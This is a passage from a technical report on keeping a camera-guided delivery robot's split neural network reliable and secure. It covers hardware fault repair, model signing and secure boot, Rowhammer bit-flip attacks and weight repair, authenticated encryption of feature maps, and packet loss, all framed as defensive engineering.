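If accuracy is still too low, the operator can retrain the network with the lost weights fixed at zero, so that the remaining weights learn to compensate. *STAR* (2026), which concerns chips that store weights as electrical resistance, notes that remapping and retraining usually need a map of each chip's faults. Retraining also needs training data and far more computing power than the robot has. The operator could retrain the network on a server while the robot works around the fault, but that robot would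 have its own version of the model, with its own hashes and known answers.

Early exits offer a repair without a fault map. Kundu, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *MENDNet*, used networks with several of these side branches, so a label can come from one before the damaged layer. To judge whether a branch is reliable, they computed

S = log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^fₖ),

where f₁ to fₖ are the branch's scores for the k classes. Hardware faults tend to make S unusually low. With three classes, scores of 10, 1 and 1 give S ≈ 10, while scores of 2, 1 and 1 give about 2.6. The second set still gives its top class a 58% probability, so a test that required only 50% confidence would accept it. MENDNet also requires S to exceed a threshold, which was 8 for VGG16 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, so it would reject that label and try the next branch.

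If no branch passes both tests, the software uses a label from a branch with an acceptable S. If no branch has an acceptable S, it returns the least uncertain label and reports that the fault lies before the first branch.

The researchers simulated permanent faults by flipping the top bit of 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights in one layer. They tested three networks on two sets of photographs. The largest reported gain in accuracy, 80.42 percentage points, appears to come from VGG16 with half the weights in a middle layer corrupted, where accuracy rose from about 11.5% to 92%. Averaged over all fault positions and rates, the gain was between 2 and 15 points, depending on the network and the set of photographs.

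MENDNet was much less effective against faults in the first layer, because they affect every branch. With half of VGG16's first-layer weights corrupted, it raised accuracy only from 11.5% to 17.3%. In WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy at every rate of first-layer faults, from 71.0% to 52.7% when 30% of the weights were faulty. This limits its value in split computing, where the robot runs the early layers. The thresholds were chosen using accuracy under the injected faults, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

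MENDNet took less time than a full run of VGG16 because many images exited at an early branch. It would suit a robot that runs a whole network locally and has a fault in a later layer. Kundu and colleagues also found that MENDNet could often locate a first-layer fault even when it couldn't correct the label.

If none of these repairs works, the robot can move the Head to its main or graphics processor, provided it has a version of the model that runs there. That processor must finish a frame every 100 ms on average to keep up with the camera. If it can't, the robot has to skip frames, send them to the server or use a smaller model.

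### Deciding when to retire an intermittent part

A rerun can hide an intermittent fault, so the robot needs to record every error, along with the time, temperature, supply voltage and, if possible, the column that produced it.

The fault rates estimated earlier suggest that two errors on the same robot are enough to suspect a defect. If neutrons cause 1.5 failures a year among 10,000 robots, two unrelated failures would hit the same robot in the same year about once in 9,000 years. The data-centre figures from Mitra and colleagues imply that about ten of the 10,000 robots would be defective, with an average of four wrong outputs each a year. If those errors occur at random, about 91% of the defective robots would have at least two in a year. The count has to cover months because a counter that resets every day would almost never reach two.

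These rates are uncertain, and the rule works only with detectors that rarely raise false alarms, such as exact checksums. With a statistical detector that raises 10 false alarms a minute, the rule would retire every robot in the fleet. Errors in many robots on the same hot day point to a shared cause rather than a defective chip.

The number of errors that justifies switching off a part should depend on what the robot loses without it. Two errors in the same column would be enough to switch that column off, since the array then runs only 6.7% slower. Before switching off the whole accelerator, the operator should test it under load and at the temperature where the errors occurred. *Hamun* (2025), designed for accelerators whose memory cells wear out, applies a similar rule to permanent faults. It estimates how much a worn-out cell will reduce accuracy and retires the affected column only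 if the reduction exceeds a limit the user sets.

### Comparing the repairs

The losses below come from different networks and fault rates, so they don't rank the methods.

| Fault duration | Repair | Added latency | Added memory | Accuracy loss that remains | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transient | Run the Head again | One extra run after an error | None | None if the fault has gone | Reasoning |
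| Transient | Clip with Ranger, ResNet18 | About 0.65% | Two limits per check | 9.78–24.76% of fault-free accuracy | Simulated lasting faults, estimated time |
| Transient, in stored weights | Reload from disk | Some missed deadlines at 4 frames a second | 1.6–1.8% | None after reloading | Injected flips, real Jetson Nano |
| Transient, in memory | Error-correcting memory | Depends on the hardware | 12.5% | None for one flip per word | Property of the code |
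| Transient | Triple execution, digit reader | About 200% | Little, with shared weights | No labels changed, but only 5 errors | Real neutron beam |
| Transient, in stored weights | NAPER | About 40% faster than triple redundancy | About 201% | Loses the benefit of averaging until repaired | Injected flips, real Jetson Nano |
| Transient | RAPID-DNN | 2.38% | Not reported | About 23 points with 10% of values corrupted | Simulated |
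| Permanent | MENDNet, VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | Less than the full network | Extra branches, size not reported | Under 1 point for a middle layer, 75 for the first, with half the weights corrupted | Simulated faults |
| Permanent | Set one of 256 multipliers to zero | Little or none | None | Depends on the 0.4% of weights lost | Calculated |
| Permanent | Switch off one of 16 columns | About 6.7% | None | None | Calculated |
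| Permanent | Retrain around the fault | None once installed | None on the robot | Depends on the fault | Not measured |
| Permanent | Use another processor | Depends on its speed | A second version of the model | Little or none if it runs the same network | Not measured |
| Intermittent | Rerun, then retire the part after repeated errors | One run per error, then as for a permanent fault | A small error log | None if every error is caught, then as for a permanent fault | Calculated from other devices' fault rates |

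## Protecting and restoring the stored model

Reloading the weights repairs a model only if the stored copy is correct. An attacker can alter a model in an update on its way to the device, in the device's storage, or in memory while the network runs. Signatures and start-up checks protect updates and storage but not memory, where an attacker can change bits after the device has checked the file.

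### Signing the update

To sign a model, the operator's software computes a hash of it and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The robot holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who reads everything on the robot still can't sign an altered model.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models made up of many files. The signature covers a list of all the files and their hashes, so the check fails if any file changes. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers often sign only some of the files, such as the weights, so attackers can alter the rest. On the robot, the list should include the scales of the 8-bit weights and the settings for preparing camera images. Changing one scale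 changes every weight that shares it, even though the stored integers stay the same.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that on servers, checking a downloaded model's signature is still a manual step. The robot's update software should check signatures automatically and reject any model that fails.

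The signed model may also differ from the one the device runs. Developers usually sign the full-precision weights, and someone else often converts them to a smaller format. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular repositories of converted language models and found that none recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to reproduce the file bit for bit. The person who did the conversion can sign the result, but that signature shows only who made the file, not whether they tampered with the weights.

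Liu and Tsai tried to repeat the conversions in four repositories. The published information alone wasn't enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files, but after they supplied a missing compiler setting and the exact recipe for some of the models, they reproduced seven of eight files. An approximate match can't rule out tampering, because harmless differences between compilers could hide random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights. In ResNet-18 that would be about 23,000 weights, far more than an attacker needs to change.

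The robot's operator can avoid this problem by doing the 8-bit conversion itself, recording the compiler and settings, and signing the result. A second machine can then repeat the conversion and compare hashes before the update is released.

### Start-up checks and old versions

An attacker can replace the model after the update software has checked its signature, so the robot should check the signature again each time it loads the model. But an attacker who can replace the model may also be able to replace the program that checks the signature.

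Verified start-up, often called secure boot, prevents a device from running altered software. The chip first runs a small program that nobody can rewrite. That program checks the signature of the next one before starting it, and so on up to the software that loads the model. If a signature is wrong, the device halts or switches to a recovery program.

*FATCAT* (2026) considers an attacker who has physical access to an edge device with verified start-up (secure boot), integrity checks on the stored weights and no open debugging ports. These protections prevent the attacker from putting an altered model on the disk, rewriting the device's software, or logging in to edit the weights, so the attacker has to disturb the hardware while the model runs. The protections aren't perfect, since earlier researchers defeated secure boot on other devices by causing hardware faults.

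Start-up software can also have bugs. NIST's *CVE-2026-24154* describes one in the Linux software for NVIDIA's Jetson edge computers. Someone with physical access could add their own options to the start-up process, which might let them run code and tamper with data. This is a realistic risk for a robot that works around strangers.

Installing a fixed version helps only if an attacker can't reinstall the old one, which still has a valid signature. The UAE Cyber Security Council recommended version 36.4.3 of the Jetson software in one advisory to fix an earlier start-up flaw, but another of its advisories lists versions before 36.5 as vulnerable, including 36.4.3. A robot that accepts any correctly signed version would still accept 36.4.3.

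The usual protection is a counter in the chip that can only go up. Each signed release contains a version number, and the device rejects any release whose number is below the counter. The operator should raise the counter only after the new release has proved reliable and replaced the recovery copy. Otherwise, the device could reject its recovery copy.

### Encryption and protected execution

Encrypting the model file protects against theft. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker with access to the circuit board could record an unencrypted model as it travels from memory to the chip. But encryption alone doesn't show whether someone has altered the file.

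An encrypted model file also needs a signature or authenticated encryption to reveal changes, because an attacker can alter encrypted weights without causing a decryption error. Many ciphers combine each bit of data with a secret bit, giving 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. If a weight is stored as 5, or 00000101, and the secret bits are 10110010, the encrypted weight is 10110111. An attacker who flips the second bit from the left changes this to 11110111, which decrypts to 01000101, or 69. With a scale of 0.01, the weight has changed from 0.05 to 0.69. The attacker doesn't need to know the weight or the key. Some other ciphers would turn the altered part into random values, also without an error.

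Many processors have a protected execution area, whose memory the ordinary operating system can't read or change. The robot can use this area to keep its secret keys, reference hashes and the code that checks them, so an intruder who controls the operating system can't simply approve an altered model. Some protected areas can also sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, so a server can check the robot's software remotely.

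The full model may not fit in the protected area, and the accelerator may be outside it. In that case the weights still have to pass through ordinary memory while the network runs.

### Why a few chosen flips do so much harm

Rowhammer attacks work because ordinary memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which heavy use of a neighbouring row can disturb.

Most random flips land on bits that hardly matter, but an attacker with a copy of the model can work out in advance which layers and bits are most sensitive, and choose flips whose effects add up. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which 13 chosen flips among the 93 million bits of a ResNet-18 cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. If each weight has eight bits, the chance that 13 random flips all hit the top bit of a weight is about one in 550 billion, whereas an attacker can choose both the bit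 and the weight.

A single bit flip in a floating-point weight can destroy a network's accuracy. In *GPUHammer* (2025), researchers at the University of Toronto induced flips in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU running networks with 16-bit weights. They tried each of four flips on up to 50 different weights and reported the worst result for each. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit, and each reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to less than 0.1%. The other two hit fraction bits and lowered it by only 0.02 percentage points.

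The researchers also tried each flip on randomly chosen weights. For one of the harmful flips, eight tries were enough, on average, to destroy nearly all accuracy, so keeping the weights secret would have offered little protection. An 8-bit Head lacks the exponent bit that made this so easy, but *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) indicates that secrecy isn't enough for quantized networks either.

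### Error-correcting memory under attack

Error-correcting memory would have repaired the flips in *GPUHammer*. On the A6000, it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows neural networks by 3–10%. NVIDIA responded to the attack by advising customers to turn on error correction. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists Jetson among the product lines the advice covers. According to AMD's security bulletin *GPUHammer* (2025), error correction on AMD cards will either fix or report such corruption.

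In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found a way to cause far more flips on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs. Their averages imply about 189,000 flips in the 16 memory banks they tested. In 387 cases, two flips fell within the same 16 bytes, which the memory can detect but not correct. In another two cases, three flips did, which can go undetected. Error correction would have repaired more than 99% of the flips, but the rest were enough for an attack.

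On an A6000 with error correction enabled, the researchers caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each forcing a reset. On the robot, a reset would be easier to handle than a wrong label because the watchdog would detect the reset. More seriously, the researchers also used bit flips to take full control of the host computer.

NVIDIA now advises operators to use error correction but not rely on it alone, according to guidance passed on to members by OSG (2026), a research-computing organisation. It also advises them to switch on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the computer's memory the GPU can reach, and to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to full control. Lin and colleagues report taking control even with the IOMMU on, but this required an undetected triple flip, and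 they found only one with error correction enabled.

Preparing the attack took about four days, so a sudden rise in corrected errors could give the operator some warning. But the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising, so the attack may still be under way even if the count is steady.

It is unclear how easily these attacks would work on a robot. Lin and colleagues found no flips on several other types of GPU memory, and the vulnerable cards were all workstation models. But earlier researchers induced flips in phone memory, so edge devices aren't immune. The attacker also has to run a program on the device, which should be difficult if the robot runs only its operator's software. A server that shares its GPU among customers may be more exposed, so the Tail needs protection too.

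### Checking and repairing weights at run time

The hashing method of Javaheripi and Koushanfar detects altered weights quickly but can't repair them.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) proposes error correction designed to withstand an attacker. An ordinary code can correct only a limited number of flips in each group of bits, so an attacker who knows the groups can put too many flips in one. SANAI uses a secret key to scatter neighbouring weights among different groups. It hides the check bits in the least important bits of less sensitive layers, so it needs no extra memory.

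In simulation, 500 chosen bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.1%, no better than guessing, and SANAI restored it to 94.9%. The fault model assumes that flips hit the protected layers but not the hidden check bits, though an attacker might flip those too. The circuit for detecting flips adds only 0.41% to the chip's area, but that figure may not include correcting them.

BARE-AI looks for changes in the network's behaviour instead. Before deployment, engineers run the clean network and record statistics for each layer, such as the share of values near zero. On the device, counters in the accelerator collect the same statistics, and a classifier decides whether the weights have changed. To find the damaged layer, BARE-AI calculates the average relative change in its k statistics:

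A = (1/k) Σ |v_now − v_clean| / v_clean

If one statistic falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and another rises from 1.0 to 1.6, the changes are 20% and 60%, so A = 0.4. BARE-AI flags layers in which A has risen unusually far above its normal value. It then calculates how far each weight w in those layers is from the layer's original mean μ, in units of the original standard deviation σ:

z = (w − μ) / σ

If z is too far above or below 0, BARE-AI resets the weight to μ. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 0.05 and a flip has changed a weight from 0.05 to 0.69. Its z is 13.8, so BARE-AI sets it to 0, which reduces the error from 0.64 to 0.05.

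| Network | Chosen flips | Clean accuracy | After attack | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 75.3% | 5.2% | 72.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 20 | 78.0% | 20.0% | 74.0% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 100, signs only | 93.1% | 29.3% | 46.9% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 100, signs only | 81.2% | 24.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, a language model | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% |

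The repair worked well on image networks when the flips made weights unusually large, but poorly when the attacker reversed the signs of weights that were already large. In the 32-bit numbers Rahaman and colleagues tested, reversing a sign doesn't change a weight's size. If the mean is close to zero, 0.2 and −0.2 are about equally far from it, so BARE-AI will either miss the altered weight or reset healthy large weights as well. Rahaman and colleagues nevertheless describe these altered weights as exactly the outliers the repair is designed to catch. The repair might work better on 8-bit weights, where flipping the sign bit usually changes the size.

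The paper's 8-bit results don't settle this because the table that reports them conflicts with another. The first table lists 94.1% recovery for the 32-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but the other shows the network at 46.9%, apparently after the same attack. If 94.1% is an accuracy, it is higher than the network's accuracy before the attack.

Detection was more consistent. Its accuracy rose from 91.3% with one random flip to 97.4% with eight, while the false-alarm rate fell from 4.2% to 2.9%. At those rates, the robot would get 17 to 25 false alarms a minute, so an alarm should trigger a hash check before any more drastic response.

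The estimated overhead for ResNet-50 was 11.94% in time, 2.58% in energy and 3.43% in chip area. These figures are for a tiny classifier designed for the chip, but the detection results come from a much larger combination of classifiers running in software. The tiny classifier's accuracy is unknown.

Reloading a signed copy restores every weight exactly, and an 8-bit copy of ResNet-50 takes only about 26 MB. BARE-AI's repair is therefore mainly useful as a stopgap for a device that has to keep running until it can reload the model.

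### Recovering from tampering

A single flipped bit is probably an accident, and reloading the layer is enough. Several damaging flips at once, repeated changes or a replaced model file suggest an attack. The whole device is then suspect, because an attacker must be able to run a program on it to flip bits with Rowhammer, and must have write access to replace the file. An attacker with physical access may also have changed other parts of the device.

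An intruder with full control of the robot could alter camera frames before they reach the Head, or change the feature map before the robot computes its authentication tag. The server would receive a valid tag either way. The first response suggested earlier, using the server while restoring the model, is therefore safe only if the software that handles the camera and the link is still trustworthy. If the operator can't confirm this, the robot should stop somewhere safe, and the server should stop relying on the robot's data.

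The robot should stop using the model immediately and save the altered weights and logs as evidence. It should then restart before reloading anything, because an intruder's program could still be running and alter the new copy too. Verified start-up checks the software, which then checks the signature and version number of the recovery copy.

Once the weights are in memory, the robot hashes them again and runs a known-answer test, which also checks any copy of the weights inside the accelerator. If the weights change again soon after, the robot has to stay out of service until someone finds the cause.

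The operator should also replace any secret keys the intruder could have read. Fault attacks can expose keys directly, and according to *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), attackers originally developed them to extract keys from cryptographic devices. The operator should install the new keys only after the robot has passed all its checks, because an intruder who still has access could read them too. The server should then refuse the old keys. The private key that signs models should never be on a robot. If it leaks, an attacker can sign models for the whole fleet, and the operator has to replace the public key on every robot.

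Finally, the operator should report the attack to its security team, which can look for the same changes on other robots and find out how the intruder got in. If the cause is a weakness in the chip, the manufacturer also needs to know. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about their attack in April 2026, and NVIDIA published updated guidance in August.

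## Securing the link between device and server

Even if its model and hardware are sound, the robot can get a wrong label if someone alters the feature map on its way to the server or the label on its way back. On a shared local network, an attacker can quite easily get between the two. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (González-Escarpeta, García Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which the attacker broadcasts forged address messages so that other devices send their traffic to the attacker's computer, which can read or change it before passing it on.

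*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) describes an attack on split networks from that position, which doesn't require tampering with the camera or the Head. The attacker collects feature maps as they pass and uses them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate examples resembling its training data. The attacker then sends generated maps to the server, which runs the Tail on them and returns a wrong label. In tests on AlexNet, splitting the network at a deeper layer produced more realistic forgeries and more confident wrong labels.

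Feature maps also reveal what the camera saw. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) presents a method for reconstructing the original image from the intermediate values of a split network. For a delivery robot, those images could show people and their front doors.

### What encryption, tags and numbering each do

Encrypting the map prevents an eavesdropper from reconstructing images or collecting maps to imitate, but an attacker can still alter it, as the earlier example of an encrypted weight showed. Without decrypting anything, an attacker could flip the top bit of every encrypted byte, which would move every value in the map up or down by 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. The encryption that Esposito and colleagues propose for a tampered link therefore works only if it also authenticates the data.

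An authentication tag reveals such changes because an attacker who alters the map can't compute a matching tag without the secret key. An ordinary checksum requires no key, so the attacker could compute a new one to match.

Neither encryption nor a tag stops a replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. The attacker could record the encrypted map of an empty pavement and resend it when a cyclist is crossing. The tag would still match, because the robot produced that message. To prevent this, the robot numbers its messages and the server rejects any message whose number it has already accepted.

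### One feature map through authenticated encryption

Authenticated encryption provides the first two protections in one operation. Suppose the robot's feature map has three channels of 28 × 28 one-byte values, for a total of 2,352 bytes. The robot and the server agreed on a secret key when they connected.

The robot first gives the map a number that it has never used with this key, called a nonce. A 12-byte counter that goes up by one for each map is enough. From the key and the nonce, the cipher generates 2,352 secret bytes and combines them with the map to produce ciphertext of the same length. It also computes a 16-byte tag that depends on the key, the nonce and every bit of the data. The robot sends the nonce, the ciphertext and the tag, a total of 2,380 bytes. The overhead is

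(12 + 16) / 2,352 ≈ 1.2%.

The server recomputes the tag from what it received. If even one bit of the nonce, the ciphertext or the tag has changed, the two tags won't match, and the server discards the map without running the Tail. An attacker who guesses a tag at random has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of succeeding.

The tag can also cover data that the robot sends unencrypted, such as its identity and its model version. The version is worth including because a map from an old Head may be incompatible with a new Tail.

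Real protocols have a similar overhead. González-Escarpeta and colleagues give 23 bytes per message for ESPHome, software that connects home sensors and switches. That would be 1.0% of the robot's map. TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, doesn't send the nonce, since each side can count the messages itself.

The nonce must never repeat under the same key. If it does, the cipher combines two maps with the same secret bytes, and an eavesdropper can cancel those bytes out and learn how the maps differ. With AES-GCM, a standard method, a repeated nonce can also help an attacker forge tags. The robot won't realistically run out of nonces. Sorescu, Chiriac and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of Lightweight Cryptographic Algorithms on Resource-Constrained IoT Platforms*, put the limit for 12-byte nonces at 2⁴⁸ messages per key, which the robot would take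 about 900,000 years to send. A restart that resets the counter to zero without changing the key is a much more likely cause of repeated nonces, so the robot should agree on a new key every time it connects.

The cipher alone doesn't prevent replays, so they need separate protection. Atul, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Security–Performance Benchmark Protocol for Lightweight AEAD on Resource-Constrained IoT Nodes*, assign both replay prevention and key handling to the application. For the robot, the simplest rule is to accept only frames numbered higher than the last one accepted, since an old frame has no value. TLS 1.3 blocks replays through its message count, except in an optional mode called 0-RTT, in which a reconnecting device sends data in its first message. An attacker may be able to replay that data, so the robot should leave the mode off.

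The label needs the same protection on its way back, and it should include the frame number. The robot can then match each label to its frame and discard any label for a frame it captured more than 250 ms ago.

### The one-off cost of connecting

The robot and the server agree on their key in an exchange called a handshake. In TLS 1.3, each side sends a temporary public value, and both can then compute the same secret, but an eavesdropper who sees both values can't. The server then signs the exchange with a private key to prove its identity. The robot also has to prove its identity, with its own certificate or a secret stored in advance. Otherwise, anyone could open a connection and pose as the robot.

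In *Testing TLS 1.3 PQC on constrained devices and microcontrollers*, Gillot, Buchanan and Turino (2026) timed handshakes between four small devices and a laptop over home Wi-Fi. They tried 36 combinations of key exchange and signature, with 1,000 handshakes for each. The ranges below cover the median times and the average energy use above idle for every combination that ran.

| Device | Time per handshake | Energy per handshake |
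| --- | --- | --- |
| Raspberry Pi Zero, 1 GHz | 14–36 ms | 3–6 mJ |
| Raspberry Pi Pico 2 W, 150 MHz | 62–172 ms | 3–10 mJ |
| ESP32, 240 MHz | 98–1,761 ms | 14–87 mJ |
| Raspberry Pi Pico W, 125 MHz | 194–758 ms | 6–27 mJ |

Handshake time depends more on the software than on the clock speed. The ESP32 has a higher clock speed than the Pico 2 W, but the cryptographic library has no optimised code for it for X25519, a common key exchange method. With the same type of signature, a handshake took 874 ms with X25519 and 98 ms with ML-KEM-512, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. The ESPHome developers, who use X25519 in a simpler handshake with different software, report about 46 ms on an ESP32. The Pico W ran out of memory in 15 of the 36 combinations.

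An ESP32 that reconnected for every frame could miss the 250 ms deadline before sending anything. The robot should therefore connect once and keep the connection open, so that the handshake hardly matters. Its computer is probably at least as fast as a Pi Zero, so reconnecting after a dropout should take a few tens of milliseconds, plus the time to open the network connection, which Gillot and colleagues didn't include. The energy is also trivial, since a computer that draws 10 watts uses 87 mJ in less than 9 ms.

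The measurements also left out the check that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate. The robot needs this check turned on, because without it an attacker could make a certificate, pose as the server and receive every feature map, even though the connection is encrypted.

The choice of key exchange mostly affects privacy. An attacker can record encrypted maps today and decrypt them years later if a powerful enough quantum computer becomes available. Tampering has to happen while the robot is driving, so a future quantum computer can't change the labels the robot receives now.

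### The cost of each message

After the handshake, the robot has to encrypt one map every 100 ms. Three methods are common on small devices. AES-GCM is the usual choice on chips with built-in circuits for AES, and ChaCha20-Poly1305 on chips without them. Ascon is newer and designed for devices with little memory and power. NIST (2025) published the final standard for it in August.

Measured speeds give an estimate of the time for one 2,352-byte map. The figures for the Raspberry Pi 5, whose processor is similar to those in phones, come from the benchmark site bench.cr.yp.to and assume a clock speed of 2.4 GHz. Oryx Embedded, which sells a cryptographic library, measured the three 64 MHz microcontrollers in *Crypto Benchmark on STM32WB MCU*, *Crypto Benchmark on STM32F3 MCU* and *Crypto Benchmark on STM32WL3 MCU*.

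| Chip | AES-128-GCM | Ascon | ChaCha20-Poly1305 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 0.002 ms | 0.005 ms | Not listed |
| STM32WB55 | 6.4 ms, or 0.23 ms with AES circuits | 2.8 ms | 3.6 ms |
| STM32F303 | 9.4 ms | 4.3 ms | 4.2 ms |
| STM32WL33 | 13.4 ms, or 0.64 ms with AES circuits | 8.4 ms | 9.9 ms |

Even the longest time is only about 5% of the deadline, and that is for a microcontroller far too small to run the first layers of ResNet-50. On a chip like the Pi 5's, encrypting 10 maps a second with either method would use less than 0.01% of one processor core. These estimates assume that speed doesn't depend on message length. Short messages take longer per byte, but at these speeds the difference doesn't matter in practice.

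A poor implementation can be thousands of times slower. One version of AES-256-GCM on the Pi 5 needed about 15,265 processor cycles per byte, compared with 1.6 for the fastest. It would take 15 ms per map, which is still fast enough for the robot. The fast versions took about as long to reject a forged message as to decrypt a genuine one. The slow version rejected forgeries at about 263 cycles per byte, much faster than it decrypted genuine messages.

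AES-GCM is clearly the best choice on chips with AES circuits. On chips without them, Ascon and ChaCha20-Poly1305 are both about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as AES-GCM in these tests. The Pi 5 figure is for Ascon-128a, the earlier version that NIST developed into the standard, so the standard's speed could differ slightly.

There is less evidence on energy use. Tran and Harrison (2026), in *Comparative Study of Encryption Algorithms in Battery Powered Thread Networks*, measured the energy use of a simulated front-door sensor that sent a small message about every 30 seconds. They found no significant difference between two early versions of Ascon, AES and no encryption, whereas the radio's transmission power made a noticeable difference. The robot sends about 300 times as many messages, and each one is probably much larger, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. Sorescu and colleagues also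 measured energy use, but they left out AES because their chip had circuits for it. Atul and colleagues designed a fair comparison of all three methods using the final Ascon standard, but their paper contains no hardware measurements. The very short computing times are better evidence that encryption uses negligible energy on the robot.

### Noise and lost packets

The network's own checks discard nearly all packets damaged by radio noise, so the noise shows up at the server mostly as missing data. Packets also disappear when the network is congested or the robot drives out of range.

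A network packet usually holds up to about 1,500 bytes, so the robot's encrypted map needs two. If each has a 1% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%,

or about 720 frames an hour. Resending usually works if there is time left. However, TCP, the protocol that normally carries TLS, delivers everything in order, so one missing packet also holds up the maps behind it. The robot would do better to abandon a late map and send the next one. DTLS, a version of TLS for separate packets, allows this.

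Error correction could avoid the wait by having the robot send a third packet that combines the other two bit by bit, with a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. The server can then rebuild the map from any two of the three, so it loses the map only if at least two go missing. By the same formula as for triple redundancy, the chance of that is about 0.03%. This reduces the losses from 720 frames an hour to about 11, but the robot has to send 50% more data. The calculation assumes that packets are lost independently. If the robot passes behind a lorry and loses everything for half a second, the third packet is lost too.

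Another approach is to train the network to tolerate lost packets. *Packet-Loss-Tolerant Split Inference for Delay-Sensitive Deep Learning in Lossy Wireless Networks* (2021) does this by removing random values from the feature map during training. In use, the device shuffles the values before packing them, so that a lost packet leaves scattered gaps like those in training instead of removing a block of neighbouring values. The server fills the gaps with zeros and multiplies the remaining values by 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of packets lost, to keep their total roughly the same. For example, if a quarter of the packets are lost, it multiplies by 4/3.

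*Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) uses a similar loss model, with 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the values missing in both training and use. It drops each value independently, which is easier to tolerate than the loss of whole packets on a real network. With the robot's map split across only two packets, losing one would remove half the map, whether or not the values were shuffled.

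Smaller packets would help, but each would need its own nonce and tag, because the server can't verify a single tag for the whole map if part of the map is missing. If the robot splits the map into eight packets of 294 bytes, each loss removes only 12.5% of the values, but the overhead rises to 8 × 28 = 224 bytes, or 9.5%. The shuffling order should also be secret. Otherwise, an attacker who can't alter the packets could still remove chosen parts of the image by blocking particular packets. The server should reject any map with more gaps than the network was trained to handle.

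### When a tag doesn't match

Ordinary checksums catch nearly all errors caused by noise before the tag is checked, so a wrong tag probably has one of the other causes described earlier, such as tampering or mismatched keys. The server must never run the Tail on a map with a wrong tag to see whether the label looks reasonable.

In ESPHome, as in TLS, the connection ends when an authentication tag fails verification. The robot then has to perform a new handshake, which creates new keys. This is enough to recover from a single accidental error. New keys do little against an attacker who is still on the link, because the attacker can break the next connection by altering one bit, without knowing any keys. If failures continue, the robot should switch to its small local model and retry the link at intervals, preferably through a different network. The operator needs to replace the robot's long-term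 keys only if somebody may have copied them.

| Event on the link | What the server receives | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise or a lost packet | Missing data | Resend if there is time, or use a spare packet or a loss-tolerant network |
| Altered map | A tag that doesn't match | Reject and reconnect with new keys; run locally if it happens again |
| Replayed map | A matching tag with an old number | Reject |
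| Delayed or blocked map | Nothing, or a map that is too late | Run locally |

### What a secure link leaves unprotected

An attacker who can't read or alter messages can still block, delay or discard them, and González-Escarpeta and colleagues note that neither TLS nor ESPHome's encryption prevents this. Jamming looks much like poor reception, but the robot doesn't need to tell them apart because it should use a local model in both cases. Deliberately overloading the server has the same effect on the robot.

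A map still gets a valid tag if a defective accelerator computed it wrongly, if the input image shows a crafted poster, or if the image was altered before it entered the Head, as in the attack simulated in Turin.

An intruder who controls the robot can use its key directly, and a thief may be able to extract the key. González-Escarpeta and colleagues cite a 2026 advisory in which the chip maker Espressif describes how an attacker with physical access can recover an AES key from its ESP32-S3 by disturbing the chip's voltage. Every robot should therefore have its own key, so that one stolen robot doesn't expose the fleet. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* proposes a detector for forged maps on the server. This makes most sense as a second line of defence against an attacker who has the key, since an attacker without it can't produce a valid tag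 for a forged map.

Encryption also ends at the server, which has to decrypt the map to run the Tail. *What Your Features Reveal* counts a curious server among the possible attackers, because its operator can try to reconstruct the camera images. A compromised server can also return any label, even over a secure connection.

Finally, an eavesdropper can still see when the robot sends messages and how long they are. This information reveals little if the robot sends a map of the same size every 100 ms. With early exit, however, the robot contacts the server only for difficult frames, so the timing of its messages reveals something about the scene.

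## Falling back to the cloud

When the robot's accelerator is unreliable but its link to the server works, the robot can send camera frames to the server, which runs the whole network. The server normally holds only the Tail, so it needs a complete copy of the model in advance. That copy can be the original ResNet-50 without the bottleneck, which may make the labels slightly more accurate than usual.

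Cloud fallback still requires most of the robot to work. The camera has to capture the frame, a processor has to compress and encrypt it, the radio has to send it, and the controller has to turn the label into steering or braking. Cloud fallback also doesn't help against a crafted poster, which may well cause errors in the server's copy of the network too.

### From feature maps to whole frames

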